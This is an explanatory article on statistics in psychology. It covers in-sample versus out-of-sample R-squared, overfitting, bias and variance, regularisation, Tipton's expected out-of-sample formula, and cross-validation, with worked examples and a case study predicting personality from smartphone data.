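# Out-of-sample prediction, in-sample fit and the generalisability crisis in psychology

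## In-sample and out-of-sample fit

In-sample fit is how closely a statistical model matches the data used to estimate its parameters. Out-of-sample fit is how closely the model, with those parameters fixed, matches data that played no part in building it. In-sample fit is nearly always better, sometimes by a wide margin. Machine learning researchers routinely judge their models by out-of-sample fit. Psychologists have mostly reported in-sample fit, and some of them now blame that habit for part of the field's trouble in replicating its published results. A related but wider dispute concerns how far the findings of a psychological study, even one that other laboratories can repeat, generalise to people, materials and situations that were not in it.

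### Models, samples and noise

A model, in this sense, is a formula that uses what is known about a case to guess something unknown. In the straight line y = a + bx, for example, x might be hours of practice and y a test score, while a and b are parameters, numbers whose values are set using data. Fitting the model means choosing the values of a and b that bring its guesses closest to the data. The usual rule is least squares, which means making the sum of the squared differences between the guesses and the observed values as small as possible.

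The data are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to learn about. Every measurement mixes signal with noise. The signal is the regular relation between x and y across the population. The noise is whatever is peculiar to one case or measurement, such as a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess or a misread scale. A second sample from the same population will have the same signal but different noise. Least squares cannot separate the two because it works only on their total.

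### Five points and two models

Suppose the true relationship is y = x, and each measurement is half a unit too high or too low. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a researcher records 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The best-fitting straight line through these points is y = 0.1 + x, which is very close to the true line. Its predictions are 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1, so it misses three points by 0.4 and the other two by 0.6.

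The most common summary of fit is R-squared, which compares the model's squared errors with those of a much lazier method, guessing the mean of y every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In the formula, $y_i$ is an observed value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction for that case and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the observed values. The line's squared errors add up to 1.2. The mean of the five values is 3.1, and their squared distances from it add up to 11.2. R-squared is therefore 1 − 1.2/11.2, or 0.89. It would be 1 if the model predicted every value exactly, and 0 if it did no better than the mean.

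Now take a more flexible model, a fourth-degree polynomial. This is a curve with terms up to x⁴ and so with five parameters, enough to pass exactly through any five points at different values of x. Its R-squared is 1. For these data the curve works out as

y = x + 0.5 − (4/3)(x − 3)² + (1/3)(x − 3)⁴.

The first term on the right is the true relationship, and the remaining terms reproduce the five measurement errors. Anyone who judged by in-sample fit alone would have to prefer this curve to the line, but two new points show how much worse the curve predicts.

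| New point | Truth | Line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| x = 6 | 6 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Overfitting means treating chance features of one sample as if they were real patterns, which makes predictions for new data worse. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) illustrated this in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* by fitting a tenth-degree polynomial to data whose true relationship was a straight line. The polynomial had a smaller error than a fitted straight line on the data used to fit it, but a much larger error on new data.

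To assess a model fairly, researchers build it on training data and test it on separate data they have kept aside, called test data. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, describes a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". The hidden part gives an unbiased assessment of the model, however it was built. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently by letting each part of a single data set serve in turn as the test data.

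R-squared carries over to test data, with one change that surprises people who know it only from published regressions. In-sample, for an ordinary least-squares line with an intercept, it cannot fall below 0, because the fitting procedure could always have settled for the mean. Out of sample there is no such floor. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) defines the statistic as a comparison between the model and a baseline that ignores the predictors, and a model that loses to the baseline gets a negative score. In the example, guessing 3.1 for both new points gives squared errors of 10.97 in total. The line's squared errors come to 0.02, for an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.998. The polynomial's come to about 241, for an R-squared of about −21. (Two points without noise are far too few for a real test, but the arithmetic is the same.)

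Another difference is that out-of-sample R-squared depends on how much training data the researcher had. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) points out that a larger or smaller sample from the same population would change the expected out-of-sample R-squared without changing the strength of the relation in the population.

### New cases of the same kind and cases of a new kind

Nearly all of the polynomial's very poor score comes from its error at x = 6. At x = 1.5, where the error has a different cause, its prediction is worse than the line's but still closer to the true value than the mean would be.

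The point x = 1.5 lies among the training points. If the population is everything between 1 and 5, this is an ordinary new member of it, and the polynomial is wrong there only because it has fitted noise. With thousands of measurements spread between 1 and 5, the noise would average out and the fitted curve would be close to the true line.

The point x = 6 lies outside the range of the training data. The polynomial terms that produce modest wiggles between 1 and 5 grow very fast beyond 5, and by x = 7 the polynomial predicts 71.5. The line does well at 6 only because the rule y = x continues past 5, which the five measurements could not establish. If y instead stopped rising at 5, as test scores do when people reach the top of the scale, the true value at x = 6 would be 5 and the line would be wrong by 1.1. No test between 1 and 5, however large, would have revealed this.

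When a model fits its training data, researchers can still ask whether it holds for new cases of the same kind from the same source, and whether it holds for cases of a new kind. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, built a formal procedure on this distinction. In cross-validation, as they define it, the researcher estimates the parameters on one sample and tests them on another from exactly the same experimental design. Under their generalization criterion, the second sample comes from a different design, so the model has to predict results under conditions that played no part in estimating it. One of their examples is the forgetting curve, which relates how much people recall to the time since they learned it. Testing a new group at the same delays would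 be cross-validation, and testing at new delays would be generalization. Their distinction is stricter than the one drawn above, since it counts even x = 1.5 as a new condition. They also show why the distinction still matters in large studies. As samples grow, the training and validation samples from one design come to look identical, so checking one against the other adds almost nothing, but a new design can still reveal that the model predicts badly.

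An unrepresentative sample creates the same blind spot. *Fooling Yourself with Cross-Validation* (1983), a short simulation study in *Personnel Psychology*, started from unrepresentative samples whose results were known to be wrong for the population. It split each sample into one part for building the model and another for checking it. Splitting a sample corrects for chance but not for how the sample was chosen, so both parts were unrepresentative in the same way and the wrong results held up well.

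In psychology, cases can differ in kind in more than one way. Suppose forty undergraduates learn a list of words in a memory experiment. Forty more undergraduates from the same university, learning the same list, would be new cases of the same kind. Pensioners would be a new kind of case, and so would a different list, or a conversation to remember instead of a list. What counts as a new kind also depends on the researcher's claim. Other lists do not matter if the conclusion is only about this list, but they matter a great deal if it is about memory for words, and the experiment includes only one list.

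### What "predicts" usually means in psychology

In the titles of psychology papers, "predicts" usually refers to an in-sample association. The researchers fitted a model to their data, found that one variable helped to account for another, and reported how well the model matched those same data. Yarkoni and Westfall collected some typical titles, including "impulsivity predicts problem gambling" in adolescent boys from poor families and "early gesture selectivity predicts later language learning", and said there were hundreds more. Such titles can give readers the impression that the field tests predictions all the time.

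A study that measures its outcome years after its predictors may still report only in-sample fit. A team may record infants' gestures and measure the same children's language years later, but if it fits a line to both sets of measurements and reports the R-squared, it has tested the line on the data used to fit it. A real test would apply the finished equation, with its numbers fixed, to new children. Yarkoni and Westfall write that someone who claims to predict half the variance in educational attainment is implicitly promising reasonably accurate predictions for a random person from the same population. That promise sometimes holds, since they say overfitting is negligible with a large sample, strong effects and only a few predictors. But in-sample fit alone does not show whether overfitting is negligible in a given study.

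### Where the debate comes from

Psychologists who built selection tests in the first half of the twentieth century already knew this. By Stone's account, Larson randomly split an educational data set in 1931 to see how much a correlation would shrink when the formula was applied to new cases. Ten years later Horst, who was trying to predict success in marriage, found a drop between the original sample and the check sample, and its size depended heavily on how the predictor was constructed. Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, explains that this happens because the best-fitting weights are fitted to the "idiosyncracies of the sample".

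A 1951 symposium paper by the psychometrician Charles Mosier is usually treated as the landmark work on cross-validation. According to Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker, in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient* (1979), Mosier warned that the correlation in the original sample overstates how well an equation will predict future observations, and called for researchers to test the equation's weights on cases that had not been used to estimate them. Busemeyer and Wang trace their own method to another proposal in Mosier's paper, "validity generalization", which they think has had much less attention than cross-validation.

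Critics also worried about new kinds of case during an earlier crisis of confidence in social psychology, decades before the present one. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes Epstein's complaint at the time that even a replicable result was unlikely to survive minor variations in stimulus conditions. Gergen argued that psychological findings are not stable over time, so psychology should be seen as a kind of history. His view attracted followers but also strong criticism, including from Schlenker, who found "undue pessimism" in it.

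The replication crisis of the 2010s brought the subject back. *Crisis Ahead?* dates the start of the crisis to 2011, when Daryl Bem published evidence for paranormal phenomena in a prestigious journal and another article showed how undisclosed flexibility in analysis could produce a significant result for almost any hypothesis. The Open Science Collaboration then repeated 100 psychological experiments, with samples large enough to give an average 92% chance of detecting the original effects. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports that between 36% and 68% of the results held up, depending on the definition of success.

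Yarkoni and Westfall interpret failed replications as failures of prediction. In their view, a model that explained behaviour well in the first sample could not predict the same behaviour in the next, even when the second team followed the original procedure closely. They wanted psychologists to adopt methods from machine learning and, in many research programmes, to prioritise prediction over explanation.

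Their proposal mostly concerned new cases of the same kind. Yarkoni took up the other question in *The generalizability crisis*, published online in December 2020 and in the 2022 volume of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely model the people in a study as a sample from a larger population but seldom do the same for the stimuli, tasks and research sites, even though their conclusions also extend beyond the particular ones used.

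## Why R-squared rises with overfitting

In-sample R-squared can never fall when a researcher adds a term to a least-squares model. The polynomial in the five-point example therefore could not have had a lower R-squared than the straight line, whatever the measurements were.

Suppose a researcher adds a fourth predictor to a regression with three. The larger model can reproduce the smaller one exactly by giving the new predictor a coefficient of zero. Least squares moves that coefficient away from zero only if doing so reduces the total squared error, so the error cannot rise and R-squared cannot fall. In practice, R-squared nearly always rises, even when the new predictor is a column of random digits, because any two columns of numbers in a finite sample correlate a little by chance.

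### How much noise can explain

The size of this rise is predictable. The outcomes of n people, measured from their own mean, can vary in n − 1 independent directions. A model with p predictors can match the outcomes in p of those directions. If the predictors have nothing to do with the outcome, those p directions contain no more of its variation than any others, so the expected share that the model captures is

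$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

The polynomial had four terms (x, x², x³ and x⁴) and five points, so its expected R-squared is 4/4, or 1. With 50 people and 20 columns of random numbers as predictors, the expected R-squared is 20/49, or 0.41. On average, one of the 20 columns would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Most real predictors carry some signal. Population R-squared, written ρ² here, is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors would explain if the researcher knew the true coefficients. The remaining 1 − ρ² is noise as far as these predictors are concerned, and the fitted model absorbs p/(n − 1) of it. This leads to a close approximation:

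$$E[R^2] \approx 1-(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{n-p-1}{n-1}$$

### What adjusted R-squared corrects

Adjusted R-squared, which most statistical software prints beside the ordinary version, runs this formula backwards to recover ρ²:

$$R^2_{adj} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

It does this well on average, though not perfectly. Karch notes in *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared* that the usual version is slightly biased, and offers a fast way to compute an unbiased alternative, the Olkin-Pratt estimator. But in a single sample with nearly as many predictors as people, the adjusted value can be far from the true value. *Designing for Prediction* includes a simulation with 620 people, 600 predictors and a true value of 0.15. Adjusted R-squared averaged 0.146, but its standard deviation was 0.27, so one study could easily have reported 0.4 or a negative number.

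The more serious limitation is that ρ² describes a model with the true coefficients, which are unknown. Researchers must predict new cases with coefficients estimated from one sample, and those contain errors. Overfitting makes the errors on the training data look too small, and it makes the errors on new cases larger than they would be with the true coefficients. Adjusted R-squared corrects only the first problem. Yarkoni and Westfall make the same point by separating the general form of an equation from the specific equation with its numbers filled in. Adjusted R-squared estimates how well the general form can predict when its coefficients are the true ones.

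### Noise, bias and variance

To see where the extra error on new cases comes from, imagine drawing many training samples and fitting the same kind of model to each. For a new case with predictor value $x_0$, let $f(x_0)$ be the true regular part of the outcome and $\hat f(x_0)$ the prediction, which changes from sample to sample. The expected squared error has three parts:

$$E\big[(y_0-\hat f(x_0))^2\big]=\sigma^2+\big(E[\hat f(x_0)]-f(x_0)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x_0)\big)$$

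The term σ² is the noise in the new case, which no model can predict. The next term is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all training samples. The last is the variance, which measures how much the prediction from one sample tends to differ from that average. The other terms are zero because the noise in the new case is unrelated to the training data and deviations from an average cancel out.

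Suppose the researcher in the five-point example repeats the measurements at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 many times, and each time uses them to predict a new measurement at x = 1.5. Each measurement's error is equally likely to be half a unit up or down.

| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five values | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Straight line | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
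| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The mean hardly changes from one sample to the next, but it is wrong in the same direction every time. The polynomial has no bias, since a straight line is one of the shapes it can take, and over many samples its wiggles average out. A researcher has only one sample, however, and in that sample the wiggles are at full size. (At x = 6 the polynomial's variance is 62.75, compared with 0.28 for the line.)

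The split between bias and variance depends on what changes between samples. In the table, only the measurement errors change, but a new survey also brings new people with new predictor values. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that holding the predictor values fixed tends to give a larger bias and a smaller variance, because less varies at random.

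### Ridge and lasso

Ordinary least squares is unbiased if the form of the model is right, and many researchers regard that as a reason to use it. But a biased estimate can have a smaller total error. Suppose the true coefficient is β and its least-squares estimate has variance v. Multiplying the estimate by a number c between 0 and 1 gives it a squared bias of (1 − c)²β² and reduces its variance to c²v. If β² equals v, halving the estimate gives a total error of v/4 + v/4, which is half the original error of v. Some amount of shrinking always helps, but the best amount depends on β, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

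Regularisation is the general name for constraints of this sort. Ridge regression chooses coefficients $b_j$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\kappa\sum_j b_j^2$$

after the researcher has put the predictors on a common scale. The penalty κ sets the price of large coefficients. At κ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and as κ grows all the coefficients shrink towards zero. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values $|b_j|$ instead. It sets some coefficients to exactly zero, because a predictor stays in the model only if it reduces the squared error by more than its coefficient adds to the penalty.

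Yarkoni and Westfall compared the lasso with least squares in two simulated data sets. In the first, which had 100 cases and 50 predictors with small effects, the lasso predicted new data better across a wide range of penalties. In the second, which had 1,000 cases and 20 predictors, five with large effects and the rest with none, least squares was hard to beat, and a lasso with too heavy a penalty did much worse.

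Least squares maximises in-sample R-squared, so a ridge or lasso model with the same predictors can never have a higher one. Anyone who ranks models by in-sample fit will therefore always reject regularisation, even when it would improve predictions on new data.

### Yarkoni and Westfall's two cases

Yarkoni and Westfall give average values of R-squared for two imaginary studies, one safe and one dangerous.

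| | 200 people, 5 predictors | 50 people, 20 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each predictor with the outcome | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| In-sample R-squared | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| True (population) R-squared | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Out-of-sample R-squared | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Twenty predictors made of random numbers would have produced most of the smaller study's R-squared of 0.45, although that study appears to be the more successful one.

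There is a slip in the description. Yarkoni and Westfall call the predictors uncorrelated, but the contributions of uncorrelated predictors simply add up. Five of them would explain 5 × 0.4², or 0.80 of the variance, and 20 would explain 20 × 0.1², or 0.20. The printed values follow if the predictors correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the outcome. When every predictor correlates r with the outcome and c with every other predictor,

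$$\rho^2=\frac{p\,r^2}{1+(p-1)\,c}$$

Setting c = r gives 0.8/2.6, or 0.31, in the first study and 0.2/2.9, or 0.07, in the second. If these are the true values, the formula for expected in-sample R-squared comes within 0.01 of both printed values. With true values of 0.80 and 0.20, it would give 0.81 and 0.53. So the word "uncorrelated" is probably the mistake, and the in-sample and true values don't need correcting, but the out-of-sample value of 0.02 has a different problem.

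### What least squares should be expected to achieve

In October 2026 the statistician Elizabeth Tipton published a way to calculate expected out-of-sample R-squared before collecting any outcomes. The formula in *Designing for Prediction* applies to a test in which the researcher predicts each case from a model fitted to all the others. The expected squared error on the missing case is the noise variance plus the variance of the prediction. (Bias drops out if the model has the right form.)

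That variance depends on leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a case's own outcome pulls the fitted model towards it. People with unusual values on the predictors have high leverage. The leverages always add up to p + 1, and if everyone has the same amount, the variance of the prediction is (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance. Uneven leverage makes it larger. Tipton captures this in a design efficiency factor, D\*, which is 1 when leverage is perfectly even and lower otherwise. Rearranged slightly, the formula is

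$$E[R^2_{oos}]\approx 1-\frac{n}{n-1}\,(1-\rho^2)\left[1+\frac{p+1}{(n-p-1)\,D^*}\right]$$

With even leverage this reduces to

$$E[R^2_{oos}]\approx 1-(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{n^2}{(n-1)(n-p-1)}$$

which makes a neat comparison with the in-sample formula. Both start from the share of variance that the predictors cannot explain. In-sample, overfitting multiplies that share by a number below 1, and out of sample it multiplies it by a number above 1. For 50 people and 20 predictors the multipliers are 0.59 and 1.76. An unexplained share of 0.93 therefore looks like 0.55 in the training data and becomes 1.64 on new cases, so R-squared is 0.45 in-sample and about −0.64 out of sample. For 200 people and five predictors the expected out-of-sample value is about 0.28, close to the printed 0.30.

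Tipton also works out how large ρ² must be before least squares can be expected to match the sample mean:

$$\rho^2_{min}=\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\frac{p+1}{(p+1)+(n-p-1)\,D^*}$$

For the smaller study, this comes to about 0.43, roughly six times the actual 0.07. Even if the predictors had been uncorrelated, with a true value of 0.20, the expected score would have been about −0.41.

These figures are reliable enough for the purpose. Tipton checked the formula against simulated data under 1,360 combinations of conditions where least squares was possible. When the model had at most half as many coefficients as cases, the median error was 0.029 with 30 cases and 0.001 with 600. The error grew as the number of coefficients approached the number of cases. The formula assumes that outcomes are equally noisy across cases and that people are not clustered, as pupils in the same class are.

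Assuming equal leverage across cases is optimistic. Normally distributed predictors would give the smaller study about −0.69, and skewed predictors can lower that figure much further. In one set of simulated designs with 100 cases and ten predictors, Tipton found an average D\* of 0.98 for normal predictors, whether or not they were correlated. It fell to 0.75 for strongly skewed predictors and to 0.55 for predictors that were both skewed and correlated.

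According to *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024), much of the older statistical literature judged models on new outcomes at the same predictor values as in the training data. The error measured this way is called "in-sample prediction error", which is easy to confuse with in-sample fit. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that, for least squares, the error on cases with new predictor values is never smaller on average. In the example, keeping the old predictor values would give a less negative R-squared, about −0.32, but a psychologist who wants to predict for new people needs the figure for new predictor values.

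A more constrained model could predict far better with the same 50 people. If all 20 predictors correlate equally with the outcome and with each other, their simple average contains all their information about the outcome. Regressing the outcome on that average means estimating one slope instead of 20, and the expected out-of-sample R-squared rises from −0.64 to about 0.01. Equal weights are correct in this example, so they introduce no bias, but Yarkoni and Westfall note that they often predict better than fitted weights in real data too. Ridge regression helps even when equal weights are not correct. For 20 uncorrelated predictors with many small effects and a ρ² of 0.07, Tipton's ridge formula gives an R-squared of about −0.03, which is much better than −0.64 but still no better than guessing the mean.

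### Two versions of out-of-sample R-squared

An average out-of-sample value of 0.02 is hard to reconcile with an expected value of −0.64, probably because the two numbers are different statistics.

For a least-squares model on its own training data, R-squared equals the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes, so many researchers treat the two as interchangeable. They are equal because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions, but this may not hold on new data. Suppose three outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, and a model predicts −3, 0 and 3. The squared correlation is 1. But the model's squared errors add up to 8 and those of guessing the mean add up to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 8/2, or −3. A model that predicted 1, 0 and −1, the outcomes in reverse order, would also have a squared correlation of 1 and an R-squared of −3.

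Squared correlation therefore forgives predictions on the wrong scale, and it even forgives the wrong sign. Out-of-sample R-squared, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define it, forgives neither. (They also allow for the fact that the baseline must estimate its mean from the training data. This would change −0.64 to about −0.57.)

Overfitted predictions have this problem of scale. Chance inflates the coefficients on the whole, so the predictions spread too widely. In the smaller study, the predictions would have to shrink to about a fifteenth of their size to be on the right scale. When least squares predicts only as accurately as the mean does, its predictions are about twice as spread out as they should be.

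The 0.02 looks like a squared correlation. Squared correlations are never negative, so chance correlations push their average above zero. In a test sample of 50, worthless predictions have an average squared correlation of 1/49, or about 0.02. Yarkoni and Westfall do not say beside the figures how they calculated them, and the notebooks in Yarkoni's *Supplemental materials for Yarkoni & Westfall (2016)* use diabetes data for all their examples. If the 0.02 is a squared correlation, it understates the point it was meant to illustrate. Readers would think the model predicts slightly better than nothing, when on the other measure it is much worse than guessing the mean.

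Which version to report depends on how the predictions will be used. A correlation, with its sign, is enough for an employer who only wants to rank applicants, but a clinician who wants to tell a patient their expected score needs a version that also accounts for scale.

### Predicting personality from smartphones

Tipton applied the formulas to a 2020 study in which Stachl and colleagues tried to predict personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone behaviour, such as calls and text messages, collected from 624 people. They reported out-of-sample correlations between 0.20 and 0.40. Tipton used the trait they had predicted best, the sociability part of extraversion. Excluding four people who had not stated their gender left a sample of 620. Least squares has no unique solution with more predictors than people, so Tipton also analysed random subsets of 25, 100 and 600 predictors.

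The in-sample values for the three subsets below follow from the adjusted values that Tipton reports.

| Predictors | In-sample R-squared, least squares | Out-of-sample R-squared, least squares | Squared out-of-sample correlation, least squares | Out-of-sample R-squared, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 600 | 0.97 | −155 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
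| 1,821 | 1.00 | far below 0 | – | 0.09 |

As predictors are added, in-sample R-squared rises to 1 and the out-of-sample least-squares predictions become very inaccurate. With 100 predictors, these predictions have a correlation of 0.24 with the outcome, so they rank people in a roughly sensible order, but they are spread far too widely. Ridge regression corrects most of this excess spread. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.28 with the outcome, which when squared matches its R-squared of 0.08.

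The poor result with 100 predictors does not mean that phone behaviour is uninformative, since the confidence interval for ρ² runs from 0.07 to 0.20. But at that size and with that arrangement of predictors, least squares would have needed a ρ² of 0.36 to predict as well as the mean. Leverage was a large part of the problem. Many measures were highly skewed, and many were missing for most participants. Filling the gaps with the median left columns in which most values were identical and a few people were far from the rest. One of these people had a leverage of 0.99. Replacing each measure with a rank-based version raised D\* from 0.35 to 0.96 and the out-of-sample R-squared of least squares from −0.17 to just above zero.

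With all 1,821 measures, Tipton estimates that the population R-squared is about 0.22, while ridge regression achieved 0.09 out of sample. Stachl and colleagues compared their out-of-sample correlations with benchmarks for effect sizes in personality research. Tipton objects that those benchmarks describe relationships in the population, so they should be compared with the 0.22. The 0.09 measures how much of the relationship a study of this size could use for prediction.

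The estimate of 0.22 should be treated with some caution because its confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.32 and the method assumes many small effects spread evenly over the predictors. The evidence for the formula comes from the simulations. Tipton warns against treating the formula's match with the result in these data as a test, since both come from the same errors.

### When in-sample R-squared does little harm

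If there are many more people than predictors and leverage is fairly even, subtracting the out-of-sample formula from the in-sample one leaves a simple rule. The expected gap is about

$$\frac{2(p+1)(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

About half of the gap between R-squared in the training sample and R-squared on new cases arises because overfitting inflates the training figure, which adjusted R-squared corrects. The rest arises because the estimated coefficients predict new cases less well than the population coefficients would. With 200 people, five predictors and a population R-squared (ρ²) of 0.31, the gap is 0.04. With 2,000 people it would be 0.004, and few readers would care which figure a paper reported.

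A small gap between in-sample and out-of-sample R-squared can still matter if the effect is small. In a study of 100 people with three predictors that truly explain 5% of the variance (ρ² = 0.05), which is not an unusual design in psychology, the expected in-sample R-squared is 0.08 and the expected out-of-sample value is almost exactly zero. A researcher should therefore compare the gap with ρ² as well as with zero.

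The rule also assumes that the researcher chose the p predictors before looking at the outcomes. Someone who tries 100 predictors and keeps the best five has fitted much more noise than a p of 5 implies. P-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result, causes the same problem. No formula based on the final model can then give the right correction, because the published p leaves out most of what the researcher tried.

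## How out-of-sample fit is estimated

A researcher who has lost count of the analyses behind a model can still find out how well it predicts, by scoring it on people who had no influence on it. But everyone kept back for testing is one person fewer for fitting. The standard methods differ mainly in how they divide people between the two uses. (Akaike's information criterion sets nobody aside, and instead adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of in-sample fit.)

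### One split, ten folds or one person at a time

The simplest method is to split the data once, at random, into training data and test data. This takes only one fit, but the model is fitted to only some of the people, so it predicts worse than a model fitted to everyone would. The score is also based on few test cases, so another random split could give a very different one.

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the sample at random into k equal groups, called folds. With 50 people and k = 10, each fold contains five. The researcher sets one fold aside, fits the model to the other 45 people and predicts the outcomes of the five. After ten rounds, everyone has a prediction from a model fitted without their data. The researcher then pools the 50 squared errors to compute out-of-sample R-squared. Hawinkel and colleagues found that computing R-squared within each fold and averaging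 the results instead can give values that are much too low in small samples, because a few people give a poor estimate of how much the outcome varies. After estimating R-squared, the researcher usually refits the model to all 50 people for later use.

Leave-one-out cross-validation takes this to the limit by making every person a fold, which means n fits for n people.

Because they train on fewer people, all these methods tend to overstate the error of the model fitted to everyone. For least squares with p normally distributed predictors and m people in the training data, the expected squared error on a new person, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

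$$\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{m-2}{m-p-2}$$

The table applies this formula to the two studies from the previous section.

| Method | Fits | 50 people, 20 predictors | 200 people, 5 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into halves | 1 | 7.97 | 1.06 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 2.16 | 1.04 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 1.91 | 1.03 |
| Leave-one-out | n | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| Target: model fitted to everyone | – | 1.75 | 1.03 |

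How the sample is split hardly affects the bias in the larger study, but in the smaller one, splitting it in half would make the model look more than four times as inaccurate as it is.

Statisticians disagree about which number of folds gives the least variable estimate. The usual view is that leave-one-out has little bias but high variance, because its training sets are nearly identical and so their errors are correlated. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, recommend k-fold for this reason. But O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that, to a first approximation, the variance of k-fold does not depend on k, and that under reasonable conditions leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme. The proof assumes that most of the variance comes from individual cases, not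 combinations of them, which may not hold for methods that select different predictors whenever one case changes. For ordinary regression scored by squared error, though, the variance objection to leave-one-out now looks weak.

The result does not carry over directly to AUC, a common score for models that sort people into two groups, such as patients and healthy controls. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient a higher score than a random control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary k-fold compares each patient only with controls in the same fold. With more folds there are fewer such pairs, so the estimate is noisier.

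### The shortcut for least squares

Leave-one-out sounds expensive, but for least squares a single fit is enough. If $e_i$ is person i's ordinary residual and $h_i$ is that person's leverage, the error the model would have made without that person is exactly

$$y_i-\hat y_{i|-i}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

where $\hat y_{i|-i}$ is the prediction for person i from a model fitted to everyone else. High leverage makes a person's residual misleadingly small, and dividing by 1 − $h_i$ corrects for this.

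For the straight line in the five-point example, the leverages at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The residual at x = 1 is 0.4, and dividing it by 1 minus the leverage, which is also 0.4, gives a held-out error of 1. Refitting the line to the other four points gives the same error, since the new line predicts 0.5 at x = 1 and the measurement was 1.5. Over all five points, the squared held-out errors add up to 3.72, compared with 1.2 for the squared residuals, and R-squared falls from 0.89 to 0.67. For the fourth-degree polynomial, every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. The held-out error is indeed undefined, because the four remaining points cannot determine five coefficients.

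With 50 people and 20 predictors, the leverages add up to 21 and average 0.42. A typical residual therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.58, or about 1.7, and its square by a factor of about 3. This raises the unexplained share from 0.55 in the training data to 1.64 on held-out people.

Leave-one-out cross-validation also gives a reason not to report squared correlations. Suppose a researcher has no predictors and guesses each person's outcome from the mean of everyone else's. Leaving out someone with a high score lowers the mean of the rest, so the guesses fall linearly as the outcomes rise. The correlation between guesses and outcomes is therefore −1, and its square is 1, the value for perfect prediction. With 50 people, R-squared computed from squared errors, as Poldrack and colleagues advise, is instead −0.04.

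### What cross-validation estimates

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that, for least squares, a cross-validated score is closer to the average accuracy of all the models the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size than to the accuracy of the model the researcher has.

The shortcut helps explain why, because it computes the held-out errors from only the residuals and the leverages. The model's real accuracy on new people depends on how close its coefficients are to the true ones. In a correctly specified linear model with normal, equally variable noise, the residuals are statistically independent of the estimated coefficients. So once the predictor values are known, the cross-validated score contains no information about how close this sample's coefficients are to the true ones. Bates and colleagues point out that a researcher could judge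 the fitted model just as well using the cross-validated score from a second data set with the same predictor values and new outcomes.

The distinction matters little when the sample is large and the predictors are few, since every sample then gives nearly the same model. In smaller studies, the relevant measure of accuracy depends on the researcher's question. Someone comparing ridge regression with least squares needs the average accuracy of each procedure. A clinic about to use one particular equation needs the accuracy of that equation, which it can measure directly by testing the equation, unchanged, on new patients.

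### How uncertain the estimate is

Small samples give imprecise scores. If a model classifies 70 of 100 test cases correctly, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 79%. Many published differences between models are smaller than this. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of diagnostic models, reports that nearly a quarter of studies had fewer than 100 participants and that about 95% tested their models only within the original data set. Poldrack and colleagues advise against prediction studies with fewer than several hundred observations.

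The simplest confidence intervals for cross-validated error are usually too narrow, because they treat the n held-out errors as independent. The errors are dependent because the models share most of their training data, and each person helps to fit the models that predict the others. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested a common variant, based on the spread of scores across folds, on 2,047 data sets. The actual coverage of its nominal 95% intervals was 55%.

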